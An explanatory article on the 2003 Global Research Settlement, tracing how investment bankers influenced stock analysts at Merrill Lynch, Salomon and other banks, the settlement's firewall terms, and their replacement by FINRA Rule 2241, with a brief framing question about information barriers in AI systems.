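# Information barriers between stock analysts and investment bankers after the 2003 Global Research Settlement, and whether an AI system can have them

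## Bank research, its conflict of interest and the 2001–2003 investigations

The Global Research Settlement was a 2003 agreement between American securities regulators and ten large investment banks. The regulators accused the banks of letting their investment bankers, who earn fees from companies, influence the stock recommendations that the banks' analysts published for investors. The banks paid about $1.4 billion and accepted court orders to keep bankers and analysts apart. Regulators extended the settlement to two more firms in 2004, and a court ended its remaining conduct terms in December 2025.

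An information barrier is a set of rules and physical or technical limits that stop information or influence from passing between two parts of one organization. An AI system can face a conflict of interest similar to the banks', for instance when one model advises a customer and also serves the company that deploys it. Whether such a system can have a barrier like a bank's is an open question, and the banks' experience is a place to start studying it.

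### Analysts, bankers and who pays for research

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker, follows a group of companies (usually in one industry) and publishes reports rating their shares for the firm's investing clients. At Merrill Lynch, then the biggest brokerage in the United States, 1 meant buy, 2 accumulate, 3 neutral, 4 reduce and 5 sell. A buy meant the analyst expected the shares to rise more than 20 percent, a neutral meant anything between a 10 percent gain and a 10 percent loss, and a sell meant a fall of more than 20 percent. These definitions come from the *Complaint* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, filed against Merrill's Internet analyst, Henry Blodget, in April 2003. Merrill gave every stock two ratings, one for the next twelve months and one for the longer term, so 3-1 meant neutral for now and buy for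 the longer term.

Companies pay a firm's investment bankers to sell their new shares and bonds to investors, which is called underwriting, and to advise on mergers. Bankers compete for this work in presentations called pitches, and the winner takes the company's managers on a roadshow to meet possible buyers. Salomon Smith Barney, Citigroup's investment bank, earned $63 million in fees from one AT&T share offering in 2000. A company that pays such a fee wants a high rating from the firm's analysts, but the firm also serves investors, who want the rating to be correct.

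Investors have mostly paid for research through commissions on their trades rather than by buying individual reports. Until 1975, the New York Stock Exchange kept commissions high by fixing minimum rates, so brokers competed on services such as research instead of price. The SEC ended fixed rates on May 1, 1975. Large investors then negotiated lower commissions, and banks came to rely on investment banking fees to fund their research departments. According to a separate SEC complaint against Merrill, by 1999 the firm's research department was a service function, not a profit center, and the firm funded it from several businesses, including investment banking. In *Behind enemy lines*, a July 2002 article in the trade magazine IR Impact, Lou Thompson, president of the National Investor Relations Institute, put Merrill's research spending in 2001 at about $1.4 billion, which he thought too much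 "for a simple marketing tool". His figure, given in a remark to a journalist, was not audited.

Close contact between analysts and bankers could protect investors, because it let analysts block bad offerings. Merrill's Internet analysts vetted share offerings before the bank took them on, and vetoed those for which they could not support a favorable rating. The limits on contact listed in the SEC's *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003) were meant to preserve the analyst's role as gatekeeper while keeping him from becoming a "marketer or cheerleader" for deals. But if analysts block every deal they cannot rate favorably, each deal that goes ahead is more or less promised a favorable rating.

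### Keeping secrets in and keeping pressure out

The older use of an information barrier in a bank is to keep inside information from people who could trade on it. When bankers learn of a merger before the public does, the barrier keeps the news from the firm's traders, salespeople and clients. The information to be guarded is specific, and investigators can often trace whether it leaked. The SEC described one such leak at Merrill. In September 1999, the investor relations staff of Tyco, a conglomerate, emailed a Merrill analyst details of an acquisition that Tyco had not yet announced and warned him that the material made him an insider. He forwarded it to an institutional client, adding that the client could not use it until after the announcement.

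A barrier between bankers and analysts instead has to keep the bankers' wishes from influencing the analyst's opinion. That influence does not require secret information. A phone call, a bonus formula or the analyst's knowledge of which companies are clients may be enough. The company being covered can also apply pressure. In February 2001 a Merrill analyst sent Tyco's finance chief an unpublished report, promised not to release it until he heard back, and described himself as a "loyal Tyco employee". This harmed the report even if no one traded on the message.

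### Examiners first, then prosecutors

SEC staff began to review how firms disclosed analysts' conflicts in the summer of 1999, before the famous emails appeared. SEC examiners then went into the largest full-service firms to ask about analysts' shareholdings, pay and reporting lines. In *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*, the SEC's chairman, William Donaldson (2003), summarized for a Senate committee what the examiners had reported in 2001. Analysts commonly covered companies that their employer underwrote. Many firms paid analysts largely according to the profits of the investment banking unit, and at some firms bankers helped to evaluate the analysts. Firms did not always know whether their analysts owned the stocks they wrote about.

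These findings are the best evidence in the record that the arrangements were widespread, at least among big firms, because the examiners chose firms by size rather than by what their emails contained. But Donaldson said "many" and "some" rather than giving counts, and the findings concern incentives and don't show whether particular reports were honest.

Eliot Spitzer, the New York attorney general, made the emails public on April 8, 2002, when he began a case in state court against Merrill, Blodget and several other analysts. He attached dozens of exhibits in which analysts disparaged stocks they were recommending. The SEC opened a formal inquiry on April 25, jointly with Spitzer, other states and the industry's two self-regulators, the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Merrill settled with Spitzer in May for $100 million. Regulators and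 the banks agreed in principle to the wider settlement that December, and the SEC filed its complaints on April 28, 2003.

Emails are very good evidence of how influence worked, because they can show what an analyst thought, which banker then called and what the bank published afterwards. But prosecutors picked these messages from a far larger correspondence to prove a case, and had no reason to include analysts who rebuffed a banker without consequence, so the emails are poor evidence of how often this happened. The cases also ended in settlements, so no court tested the regulators' reading of any message. The events below are allegations in that sense, though the quoted emails are the analysts' own words.

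### Henry Blodget at Merrill Lynch

Blodget ran Merrill's Internet research from February 1999 to December 2001. Within weeks of arriving, he told bankers and research managers that his team was spending 85 percent of its time that week on banking and 15 percent on research. He warned that the team's reputation with investors might suffer if this continued.

The longest trail of messages concerns GoTo.com, a company that sold advertising alongside web searches. In September 2000 Merrill won the job of raising private capital for GoTo's European subsidiary, and it took up research coverage of GoTo in connection with that job. In November Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion of the stock and suggested a 2-2 rating. The analyst replied that there was no reason to own the shares, that she did not want to lose customers' retirement money to please GoTo's managers, and that "the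 whole idea that we are independent from banking is a big lie". But her message also included a statement by the banker responsible for GoTo that a 3-2 was fine with him and that the analysts were free to decide. In early January research management still favored a 3-2. One of the bankers replied that he had expected a 3-1 once the shares reached $10 and doubted anybody wanted to see a 3-2. The shares touched $10 the following week, and on January 11, 2001 Merrill opened coverage at 3-1. When a client asked Blodget that day what was interesting about GoTo apart from banking fees, he answered "nothin".

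Merrill raised the rating to 2-1 in April. On May 6 Blodget told a client that the shares had run too far, yet Merrill recommended them again on May 22 and 23. On May 25 GoTo's executives told a Merrill banker that they were leaning toward another bank for their next share offering. A few hours later an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade, and Blodget cheered it with an obscenity. Merrill published the downgrade on June 6, the morning GoTo announced underwriters that did not include Merrill. Downgrading a stock that has doubled is ordinary practice, and the draft gave the doubling as its reason. The timing looked bad because the shares had closed at $23.43 on the day of the last recommendation and at $22.75 on the day of the draft, so the valuation had hardly changed.

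For six other companies the SEC set Merrill's published ratings beside messages that Blodget or his colleagues wrote at about the same time.

| Company | Merrill's published rating | Blodget in private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfoSpace | 1-1 until December 11, 2000, as the shares fell from $140 to about $14 | "piece of junk" (October 20, 2000) |
| Internet Capital Group | 2-1 on September 25, 2000 | "Going to 5", with the shares at $12 to $15 (October 5) |
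| 24/7 Media | 2-2 on November 8, 2000 | Dismissed a key product, its advertising software, in crude terms (October 10) |
| LifeMinders | 2-1 on December 21, 2000 | "Shame on me/us" for giving it the benefit of the doubt (December 4) |
| Excite@Home | 2-2 on March 8, 2001 | "as a standalone business, it's falling apart" (January 29) |
| Homestore | 1-1 on May 10, 2001 | The shares were "overdone" (May 6) |

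Some rows are less damning than others. An analyst who calls a stock overdone after a strong run is judging its price and may still think well of the company. In the InfoSpace exchanges, one of Blodget's colleagues wrote that he still believed in the company for the long term. In its January 26, 2001 report on Excite@Home, Merrill described the outlook as dismal and said its analysts had no confidence in a recovery, so anyone who read past the rating got much of the bad news. Secondhand accounts also need care. IR Impact linked the "going to 5" message to CMGI, an Internet investment company, but the SEC's complaint links it to Internet Capital Group.

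Counts of ratings avoid the selection problem because they cover everything an analyst published. Blodget gave no Internet stock a 4 or a 5 in three years. A junior analyst told the managers of a banking client that Merrill's ratings ran from 1 to 5 "but we don't cover anything below a 3". The count does not show why low ratings were missing, since an analyst who prefers to follow companies he likes will also publish few sell ratings.

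An episode involving three stocks comes closer to isolating the bankers' effect. In November 2000 a senior analyst drafted a note downgrading InfoSpace, OpenWave and Aether, all wireless or Internet companies, from 1-1 to 2-1. According to the SEC, research management responded by arranging a meeting with Aether's bankers, who argued against the downgrade. Aether's managers then got a meeting to argue against it too. In December Merrill downgraded InfoSpace and OpenWave but left Aether at 1-1. This is one case, and Aether's managers may have had good arguments, but they got to make them because their bankers had intervened.

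Merrill's analysts told an institutional client that nothing about GoTo was interesting. They told two of the firm's own retail brokers, who had asked, that Internet Capital Group was a disaster and that there was no reason to buy Excite@Home. Customers who relied on the rating, which Merrill printed in large bold capitals in the corner of the report, did not hear these candid opinions.

### Jack Grubman at Salomon Smith Barney

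Jack Grubman was the best-known telecommunications analyst. The SEC's *Complaint* against him puts Salomon's banking fees from the companies he covered at $359 million in 1999, $331 million in 2000 and $101 million in 2001. His pay for those years was a little over $22 million, $20.2 million and $6.5 million, or about 6 percent of the fees each year. That ratio is strikingly steady, but three years are too few to establish a formula, and telecom shares were collapsing by the last of them.

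Salomon also had its bankers, institutional sales force and retail brokers score the analysts. For 2000, the bankers gave Grubman their highest score and ranked him first, while the retail brokers ranked him last. Hundreds of the brokers wrote in to criticize him, many over his ties to banking. Some of that was anger about losses, since the same brokers had ranked him fourth of 159 for 1999, when his picks were still rising. Their opinion did him little harm that year. In a January 2001 email, Grubman wrote that he never worried much about reviews, and pointed to the trading commissions and banking revenue he brought in.

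The clearest case of bankers blocking downgrades dates from April 2001. Winstar, a telephone company that Grubman covered, declared bankruptcy on April 18, and he told colleagues that six similar companies "must not remain buys". Salomon's head of investment banking phoned to tell him not to downgrade them, because the companies would be angry and the bank would lose business. The head of telecom banking also phoned and said that some of the companies were more sensitive than others. Grubman kept all six ratings unchanged until June 18, when he moved the first company to neutral, and he didn't move the last two until November 1. In the meantime he wrote to his superior, Salomon's head of US equity research, that he had wanted to downgrade months earlier "but got huge pushback from banking".

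One of the six, a small telephone company called Focal, had paid Salomon about $11.8 million in banking fees. On February 21, 2001, Grubman's team repeated its buy rating on Focal with a target of $30, roughly twice the share price. Focal still complained about the note. Grubman then told two bankers that if he heard another word he would give the stock its proper rating, a 4, and he called the company a pig. The SEC treated two of his notes on Focal as fraudulent, along with three on Metromedia Fiber, a network builder that had paid Salomon about $49 million. On April 19, Grubman told a banker that he would downgrade Metromedia if it failed to close a $350 million loan. Eleven days later he published a note that listed the company among his favorites and did not mention his doubt about the loan.

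The AT&T upgrade, the most famous episode of the period, fits the usual account less well. Grubman had rated AT&T neutral since 1995 and had often disparaged it. Sanford Weill, Citigroup's chairman and co-chief executive, sat on AT&T's board, and AT&T's chief executive sat on Citigroup's. In late 1998 or early 1999 Weill asked Grubman to take a "fresh look" at the company. On November 5, 1999 Grubman sent Weill a memo titled "AT&T and 92nd Street Y", which reported progress on the fresh look and asked for help getting his children into the Y's sought-after Manhattan preschool. On November 29 he announced an upgrade from neutral straight to buy. Weill called a member of the school's board in December, the children got their places in March 2000, and Citigroup pledged $1 million to the Y over five years.

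Salomon also profited. When AT&T compared banks for a planned sale of shares in its wireless business, it gave 55 percent of the weight to its view of their analysts. In its pitch book, Salomon emphasized Grubman's support for AT&T and promised that he would help market the deal. AT&T gave him the highest possible score and made Salomon one of three lead banks. Three weeks after the offering, Grubman cut his price target for AT&T, and by late October 2000 he had returned its rating to neutral.

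Grubman later told a friend by email that he had upgraded AT&T for the preschool, not for the banking deal as everyone thought. He wrote that Weill had wanted the AT&T chief's vote in a boardroom fight with John Reed, Weill's co-chief executive. The email was a private boast, and the SEC did not make Weill a defendant. It charged the AT&T report as a breach of exchange rules, because Grubman had not disclosed the conflict, rather than as fraud. If his account is even partly right, a wall between research and banking would have failed to prevent much of the problem, because the request came from the head of the parent company and the reward was a favor outside any bonus formula.

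### Habits, payments and hot shares at other firms

Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB) tied pay to deals more directly. The Alabama Securities Commission (2003) found in a consent order that bonuses for CSFB's technology analysts depended on what the bank earned from specific banking transactions. Bankers also pressed analysts to start or keep up positive coverage to win or hold business. According to the order, CSFB published opinions on Digital Impact and Synopsys that its analysts did not hold. The SEC's *Complaint* against the firm covers July 1998 to December 2001, when CSFB used analysts to help solicit and carry out banking work.

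The SEC's summary of its case, *Credit Suisse First Boston LLC, f/k/a Credit Suisse First Boston Corporation*, quotes a CSFB analyst's email about the "unwritten rules" he had "learned" from the technology bankers. The first, which a banker told him after he downgraded a company, was to say nothing if he could not say something positive. He learned the second after he published cautious comments on another company and its chief executive told CSFB it would never get his business. A banker then asked the analyst why he could not go along with the other analysts. Once an analyst follows such rules out of habit, bankers no longer need to pressure him, so a search of the next year's messages may find no evidence of their influence.

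Some of the money came from outside the analyst's own firm. The SEC charged UBS Warburg and Piper Jaffray with taking payments for research without disclosing them. It also charged both firms, along with Bear Stearns, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley, with making such payments. The regulators' summary does not describe individual cases. It is not obvious how a barrier inside a bank would prevent this practice, which calls for disclosure or a ban.

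Banks also gave shares in "hot" offerings to executives of companies whose business they had or wanted, a practice the industry called spinning. A hot offering's shares trade above the offer price as soon as the market opens, so anyone who gets them at the offer price has a nearly certain gain. The SEC alleged that Salomon engaged in spinning from 1996 to 2000. According to an order by the State of Maine, CSFB's brokers ran the executives' accounts, and some executives made more than $1 million. Datamation reported on a New York lawsuit that sought over $28 million from five telecom executives who had received shares from Salomon. One was the chairman of Metromedia Fiber. Salomon had underwritten two of that company's offerings, and Grubman had published the notes on it that the SEC called fraudulent. Spinning did not require an analyst to do anything, but it shows what the banks would give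 executives to win the mandates that favorable research also helped to win.

### The charges and what the two men paid

The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) alleges that, from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later, all ten firms let investment banking inappropriately influence their analysts and failed to manage the conflict of interest. The other charges differed considerably between firms.

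| Charge | Firms |
| --- | --- |
| Fraudulent research reports | CSFB, Merrill Lynch, Salomon Smith Barney |
| Exaggerated, unbalanced or unsupported research | Bear Stearns, CSFB, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Piper Jaffray, Salomon Smith Barney, UBS Warburg |
| Receiving undisclosed payments for research | Piper Jaffray, UBS Warburg |
| Making undisclosed payments for research | Bear Stearns, J.P. Morgan, Morgan Stanley, Piper Jaffray, UBS Warburg |
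| Spinning of hot share offerings | CSFB, Salomon Smith Barney |
| Failure to supervise research and banking | All ten |

Seven of the ten banks faced no fraud charge, and the regulators did not accuse J.P. Morgan or Morgan Stanley of publishing unsound research. Popular accounts in which all ten banks lied to investors overstate what the regulators alleged.

No firm admitted or denied the allegations, though Citigroup agreed to a statement of "contrition", as PBS (2003) reported. The firms had a practical reason not to admit fault, because investors were already suing and plaintiffs cannot use a settlement without an admission as evidence. IR Impact's article on the earlier Merrill settlement cites an unnamed legal source who thought Spitzer would have taken $50 million instead of $100 million if Merrill had publicly admitted fault.

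Grubman paid $15 million and Blodget paid $4 million, each half as a penalty and half as the return of gains. The regulators barred both men from the securities industry for life, and neither admitted nor denied the charges. Grubman's payment was less than a quarter of the $67.5 million, including severance, that he had received from Salomon between 1999 and his departure in August 2002. The SEC charged Blodget with fraud only over GoTo and treated the other six companies as breaches of NASD and exchange rules on fair communication, although it charged Merrill with fraud over both GoTo and InfoSpace. Two research executives above Grubman, John Hoffmann and Kevin McCaffrey, later settled charges that they had failed to supervise him, also without admission, as reported in Investment Executive's *SEC settles with former Saloman research executives*. A federal judge approved the main settlement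 on October 31, 2003, and Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners joined in August 2004, according to the SEC's *Spotlight on The Global Research Analyst Settlement*.

### The policies the firms already had

From 1999 to 2001, Merrill's policy manual, which the SEC quoted at length, forbade staff to disclose a pending rating or change of opinion to anyone inside or outside the firm before publication. It allowed narrow exceptions, such as letting bankers and the covered company check a draft for factual accuracy. The SEC found that none of the disclosures in its complaint qualified for an exception.

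People broke the rule openly. In August 2000 a junior analyst sent Blodget and a research manager a list of proposed rating changes and mentioned that a banker had seen it and was "fine with it". In November Blodget told a banker what he would probably do to CMGI's rating, two days before he did it. In the GoTo case, the banker who pressed for a 3-1 wrote that he had discussed the plan with Research Compliance, which had to approve every new rating. In July 2001, after two and a half years in charge, Blodget wrote that some of these contacts may have been a "technical violation" of policies whose content he had "now learned".

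The SEC stressed Merrill's weak enforcement, saying the firm did not monitor analysts' communications well enough to catch the disclosures. The documents show two other weaknesses. First, the manual had the older purpose of an information barrier, which was to prevent the misuse of market-sensitive information and the appearance of impropriety. It was meant to keep a rating secret until publication, but an analyst could keep a rating secret and still choose the one a banker wanted. Second, the firm gave analysts an incentive to help its bankers. In November 2000 research management asked every equity analyst to report their contributions to investment banking, as part of the annual review used in setting pay. Blodget's answer listed more than 52 completed or possible deals and about $115 million of revenue.

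There is less evidence about written rules at the other firms. In his summary of the SEC examinations, Donaldson mentioned that some firms had policies on analysts' own shareholdings. He also mentioned poor compliance with industry rules that required firms to monitor employees' private investments.

In late April 2002, while Merrill was in talks with Spitzer, its chief executive, David Komansky, promised new policies for the research department and said the firm would "redouble our enforcement of existing policies" (CNN/Money, 2002). Less than a month later Merrill agreed with Spitzer to cut the link between analysts' pay and investment banking.

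## What the settlement required and which rules replaced it

Merrill's old manual required analysts to keep a rating secret until publication, but the firm still credited them for the banking deals they helped win. The settlement addressed both analysts' incentives and their contact with bankers. Its conduct terms are in the SEC's *Addendum A*, 27 pages of undertakings. These formed part of each firm's court judgment, so a bank that ignored them was disobeying a federal judge as well as its regulators.

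### Authority over analysts

The settlement required firms to keep research and investment banking as separate units and barred analysts from reporting to bankers, even indirectly. It defined investment bankers as everyone who worked mainly on banking business, anyone they supervised, and their own supervisors up to the management of the banking division. Executives above the division did not count, so the heads of research and banking could report to the same person, provided that person had no direct responsibility for banking.

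The settlement left a gap for executives who oversaw both analysts and bankers. Sanford Weill, who asked Grubman to take a fresh look at AT&T, helped run the parent company and might not have counted as an investment banker. A broader clause required firms to stop any employee from seeking to influence research "for purposes of obtaining or retaining investment banking business", but by Grubman's account Weill wanted a boardroom vote, so that clause might not have covered him either.

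Bankers also lost their say in analysts' performance reviews. They could not influence whether analysts started or stopped covering a particular company, and the firm could not consider the fees it had earned or hoped to earn from that company in these decisions. The ban did not apply to decisions about whole categories of companies, including "all issuers underwritten by the firm". A company that hired the bank to sell its shares could therefore still expect coverage, though the terms gave it no right to a good rating. A firm that stopped covering a company had to publish a final report explaining why, which made it harder for analysts to drop an embarrassing stock quietly.

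Senior managers outside banking set the research budget. They could consider the firm's total revenue but not specific banking revenues, and they could not take advice from bankers. The parent company's audit committee checked the process each year. The settlement did not supply a lasting source of money to replace the banking fees that had supported research. In a year with few deals, a bank could still cut research because its total income had fallen.

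### Pay

Research managers and senior managers set analysts' pay, again without bankers. Pay could not depend on banking revenue "directly or indirectly", but it could depend on the results of the whole firm. At a bank that earns much of its profit from deals, this lets analysts' bonuses rise in a busy year for mergers and share offerings. The link is far weaker than the one between Grubman's pay and the fees from companies he covered, because no single client makes much difference to the firm's results.

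The settlement also required firms to base a "significant portion" of a lead analyst's pay on quantifiable measures of the quality and accuracy of the analyst's research. A firm could measure accuracy by comparing its analysts' ratings, price targets and forecasts with those of other firms or with a market index. It could measure quality using surveys of investing clients, independent rankings and the opinions of its own sales staff.

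Addendum A did not set a percentage or specify how to weigh accuracy against popularity, which can diverge. Salomon's retail brokers turned against Grubman only after his picks had fallen, so their opinion would have been a late warning. Managers could also consider seniority, productivity, client interest in the analyst's industry, and what other employers would pay. They had to write down their criteria in advance and document the basis for each lead analyst's pay. A committee of the parent company's board reviewed the process every year.

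### Communication

Addendum A required firms to physically separate analysts from investment bankers to prevent information from passing between them, intentionally or not. It also required a firewall that banned communication between the two groups except for a list of permitted contacts. Many of these contacts required a chaperone, a lawyer, compliance officer or research manager who either passed messages between the two sides or was present when they talked.

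With a chaperone, a banker could ask an analyst about the merits of a proposed deal, a possible client or trends in an industry. An analyst could start a conversation only about market or industry trends, and could give bankers only the kind of information an analyst might give investors. Neither side could use these conversations to get the analyst to identify potential deals.

Analysts could also speak to the commitment committee, the group inside a bank that decides whether to take on a deal. The bankers working on the deal could attend, but the analyst had to have a chance to speak without them. This preserved the analyst's ability to block a bad offering and removed the most obvious source of pressure, the bankers' presence. The committee still learned the analyst's opinion before the bank took on the deal, and the analyst learned who might soon be a client.

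The limits loosened once the bank had won the work. Analysts could give their views on price and structure to the equity capital markets group, the staff who design and price share offerings, and pass on what investors had told them. The terms did not require a chaperone for these conversations. Analysts could also explain the deal to the firm's sales force. If ten or more salespeople were listening, a lawyer or compliance officer had to attend, the analyst's remarks had to be fair and balanced, and the firm had to keep a log.

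Analysts and bankers could still talk freely about subjects unrelated to research or banking, such as football. The firm had to rely on them, and on a duty to report any attempt at influence, to keep those conversations from turning to research or banking.

### Tasks

Analysts could no longer take part in pitches, contact companies to solicit banking business, or join roadshows. Bankers could not direct them to market a deal to investors. These bans ended work that had occupied much of Blodget's team in his first weeks at Merrill.

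The restrictions still allowed analysts to do some selling. After the bank had won a public offering, an analyst could discuss it with investors, as long as the company's managers and the bankers did not appear alongside. For groups of ten or more investors, a lawyer had to be present, the discussion had to be logged and the analyst had to give a balanced account. For smaller groups, the analyst needed only a reasonable basis for any opinion, so an analyst could telephone one large fund without a lawyer on the call.

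The pitch ban also could not stop companies from considering analysts' opinions when they chose a bank, as AT&T had done. Under the new terms, Salomon could not have sent Grubman to a pitch, but AT&T could still have read his published reports.

### Checking

Each firm had to set up an oversight committee that included research managers and excluded bankers. The committee reviewed rating changes and large changes in price targets, in advance where practicable. It also had to review reports periodically to see whether a rating ought to change. This periodic review could catch downgrades that bankers had blocked, as they did with Grubman's telephone companies, which a review of changes alone would miss.

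An independent monitor, subject to the regulators' approval, examined whether each firm's new procedures worked. The firm paid the monitor but could not dismiss them without written consent from SEC staff, and the two could not do other business together for three years afterwards. A firm that found a recommendation too burdensome could propose an alternative, but SEC staff made the final decision. According to the SEC, the review of the first ten firms came 18 months after the judgment. In the version of Addendum A whose dates fit the two firms that joined in 2004, the review began in April 2005 and the firm had to certify its own compliance in October 2008. The monitor therefore inspected each firm only once, and the SEC's confidentiality rules protected the report from disclosure.

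The settlement required firms to give investors more information. Within 90 days of the end of each quarter, a firm had to post a downloadable list of its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts, with the analysts' names. Anyone could then compare the analysts' calls with how the shares performed. The firm also had to warn on the first page of every report that it did business with the companies it covered and might have a conflict of interest.

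These requirements applied only to written research on shares and related securities, and mainly to research on American companies or foreign ones whose shares traded chiefly in the United States. The definition of research excluded work on bonds and analyses that salespeople or traders wrote for clients, even if those analyses included a recommendation. A general clause forbade firms to knowingly do indirectly what they could not do directly, but enforcing it would require evidence that a firm had acted knowingly.

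### Rival ratings on the customer's receipt

The independent research terms gave customers a second opinion rather than restricting the bank's own analysts. For five years, each bank had to contract with at least three research providers that did no investment banking and were not significant competitors in brokerage. The bank had to give customers these providers' reports for free.

An independent consultant chose the providers, because a bank choosing its own could pick uncritical or useless ones. The consultant had to consult the bank but had final authority over what to buy. The consultant could not have had a significant financial relationship with the bank in the previous three years, and could not have any financial relationship with it for three years afterwards. The selection criteria included the providers' conflicts of interest, past accuracy and cost, whether customers used their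 work, and whether they had enough other clients to be independent of the bank paying them.

Under the terms, a broker who recommended a share that the bank covered had to mention that free independent research was available. The trade confirmation and regular account statements then showed the bank's rating next to an independent one that the consultant chose. If these terms had been in force in January 2001, a Merrill customer who bought GoTo on a broker's advice might have seen another firm's rating beside Merrill's 3-1, though only after placing the order.

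Several exceptions narrowed the scheme. A bank's three providers did not all have to cover every company, and the bank could keep publishing on a stock that none of them covered. Institutions with at least $10 million in securities got the notices only if they asked. Independent research could also be a survey of other firms' ratings, including those of investment banks. If all the banks were too optimistic, the average of their ratings would be too. The drafters evidently saw part of this problem, because they did not allow a consensus figure to be the only independent rating on a confirmation.

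### The payments

Cydney Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley, reproduced the breakdown that regulators announced in April 2003 for the first ten firms.

| Part | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Penalties | $487.5 million |
| Disgorgement (return of gains) | $387.5 million |
| Independent research | $432.5 million |
| Investor education | $80 million |
| Total | $1,387.5 million |

The penalties include the $100 million that Merrill had agreed to pay in 2002. The SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement* puts penalties and disgorgement at $894 million instead of $875 million because it includes the $19 million from Grubman and Blodget.

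Half of the $775 million from the nine firms other than Merrill went into funds for customers who had bought particular stocks through the firm accused of misleading them, and the states got the other half. Seven of the ten firms paid for investor education. The firms couldn't deduct the penalties from their taxes or recover them from insurers.

Almost a third of the money, $432.5 million, went to independent research. Spread over five years, that was $86.5 million a year for all ten banks together, far less than the $1.4 billion that Merrill alone spent on research in one year, by Lou Thompson's unaudited estimate.

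Judge William Pauley, who oversaw the settlement in New York, found a conflict of interest in the payment arrangements. The parties had planned to deposit the money in the court system's usual accounts, but an affiliate of one of the defendants managed those accounts for a fee. The parties moved the money to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at Pauley's suggestion.

The banks also signed a voluntary agreement to restrict spinning, which a barrier between analysts and bankers would not have touched.

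### From twelve firms to the whole industry

Addendum A bound only the twelve firms that had settled by 2004, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the whole industry to separate research from banking. The self-regulators implemented the Act's requirements through NASD Rule 2711 and New York Stock Exchange Rule 472. According to a regulatory notice reproduced by vLex, the two rules differed in substance only in the records a firm had to keep of its analysts' public appearances.

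In February 2003 the SEC adopted Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC), which requires analysts to certify that a report reflects their true views and to disclose any pay connected to the specific recommendation. Had it applied to Blodget's GoTo report, he would have had to certify that the 3-1 rating was his own opinion. The rule makes a deliberate lie riskier, but it has less effect on an analyst who has come to believe what his bankers want to hear, because he can sign honestly.

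GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in a study of analyst conflicts that the industry rules were looser than the settlement in some respects. The sanctioned banks therefore faced stricter terms than their competitors, and soon asked for relief. Addendum A already provided that if regulators adopted a rule "with the stated intent to supersede" a term, the rule would replace it automatically. In the 2004 version, the parties also expected the SEC to agree to a change to any term still in force in October 2008 unless it thought the change was against the public interest, though a court would have to approve the change.

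In March 2010 Pauley released the firms from some of the settlement's terms, according to a record in NYU's database of securities enforcement. Posner reports that the firms wanted to end all the restrictions, and that the SEC opposed this but did not object to removing some. The court removed terms where it considered the protections in industry rules comparable, including the bans on bankers' input into analysts' pay and on analysts soliciting business. NASD and exchange rules still prohibited these practices, so the change affected which rules banned them more than what firms could do.

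The surviving terms covered the research budget, physical separation, company-specific coverage decisions and the oversight committee. Analysts kept the right to address the commitment committee without the deal's bankers present. Bankers still needed a chaperone to discuss a proposed deal with an analyst. The firms had also asked to let bankers and analysts discuss industry trends without a chaperone, but the court refused. The refusal suggests the judge did not accept that general conversation was safe just because no deal was under discussion, though Posner does not report his reasons.

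The court also let analysts and bankers question a company together before an offering, provided a chaperone attended. Addendum A had required analysts to do this vetting, called due diligence, without bankers present. *Modifications to Global Research Settlement Pave Way for Chaperoned Research*, a note from the law firm Davis Polk, argued that joint sessions would spare companies from answering the same questions several times and could produce a better discussion.

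Congress relaxed the industry rules for smaller companies in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012. The Act created a category called emerging growth companies, at first defined as those with annual revenue below $1 billion. For these companies' initial public offerings, the SEC and the self-regulator could no longer prohibit analysts from joining meetings with management that bankers also attended. The Act also ended the waiting periods that had kept analysts from publishing just after such an offering. It limited what regulators could put in their rules but left court judgments unchanged, so Goldman Sachs and the other sanctioned banks were still bound by Addendum A. Their analysts would have needed an exception to join meetings that analysts at other banks could now attend.

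### FINRA Rule 2241

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which had succeeded NASD as the brokers' self-regulator, replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241 in 2015. In the Federal Register notice (2015), FINRA said the new rule would keep the core of the old one, cover more kinds of conflict and give firms "some flexibility in compliance".

*Time to Move On*, a January 2026 article by FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, describes the rule's main prohibitions. Bankers may not review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Analysts may not solicit banking business, and a firm may not pay them for contributing to it. Firms must also have information barriers and other safeguards "reasonably designed" to insulate analysts from bankers. The rule covers more than 250 firms that the settlement did not cover, although firms with very little banking business are exempt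 from some provisions.

In some respects Rule 2241 is broader than Addendum A. It requires firms to identify and manage any material conflict that affects research, whether or not it comes from investment banking. It also forbids them to give research to favored clients first. Merrill's Internet analysts had published favorable ratings while telling an institutional client something different, and a rule about fairness between clients comes closer to addressing that behavior than a firewall does.

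Unlike the settlement, the rule has no blanket ban on communication between analysts and investment bankers, and it lets firms decide when chaperones are appropriate.

### A banker on an analyst's call

The banks argued for ending the settlement partly by citing examples of contact that they considered harmless. The first rows below show three of these examples, which come from a summary of the banks' court motions by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The remaining rows show some practices that the banks did not ask to bring back.

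| Contact | Addendum A as written | Rule 2241 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A banker silently joins an analyst's call with a company's managers | Prohibited, on the banks' reading | Allowed if the firm manages any conflict |
| A banker asks an analyst for the dial-in details of a public research call | Prohibited, on the banks' reading | Allowed if the firm manages any conflict |
| A banker tells an analyst that a client would like an introduction | Prohibited, on the banks' reading | Allowed if the firm manages any conflict |
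| A banker discusses a proposed deal with an analyst | Allowed with a chaperone | Depends on the firm's safeguards |
| An analyst helps to pitch for a deal | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A banker influences an analyst's pay | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The dial-in example is easy to accept. Addendum A exempted conversations unrelated to research or banking, but a public research call is related to research, so the exemption did not apply. A banker's request for a telephone number is unlikely to lead an analyst to change a rating.

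In a harder case, an analyst is questioning a company's finance chief about falling profits, and a banker who hopes to sell the company's shares dials in on mute. The settlement prohibited this because its firewall allowed only listed contacts, and this was not one of them. Under Rule 2241, the firm has to consider whether the banker's presence could put pressure on the analyst. It might let the banker listen, require a compliance officer to listen too, or refuse because the banker is about to pitch for the company's business.

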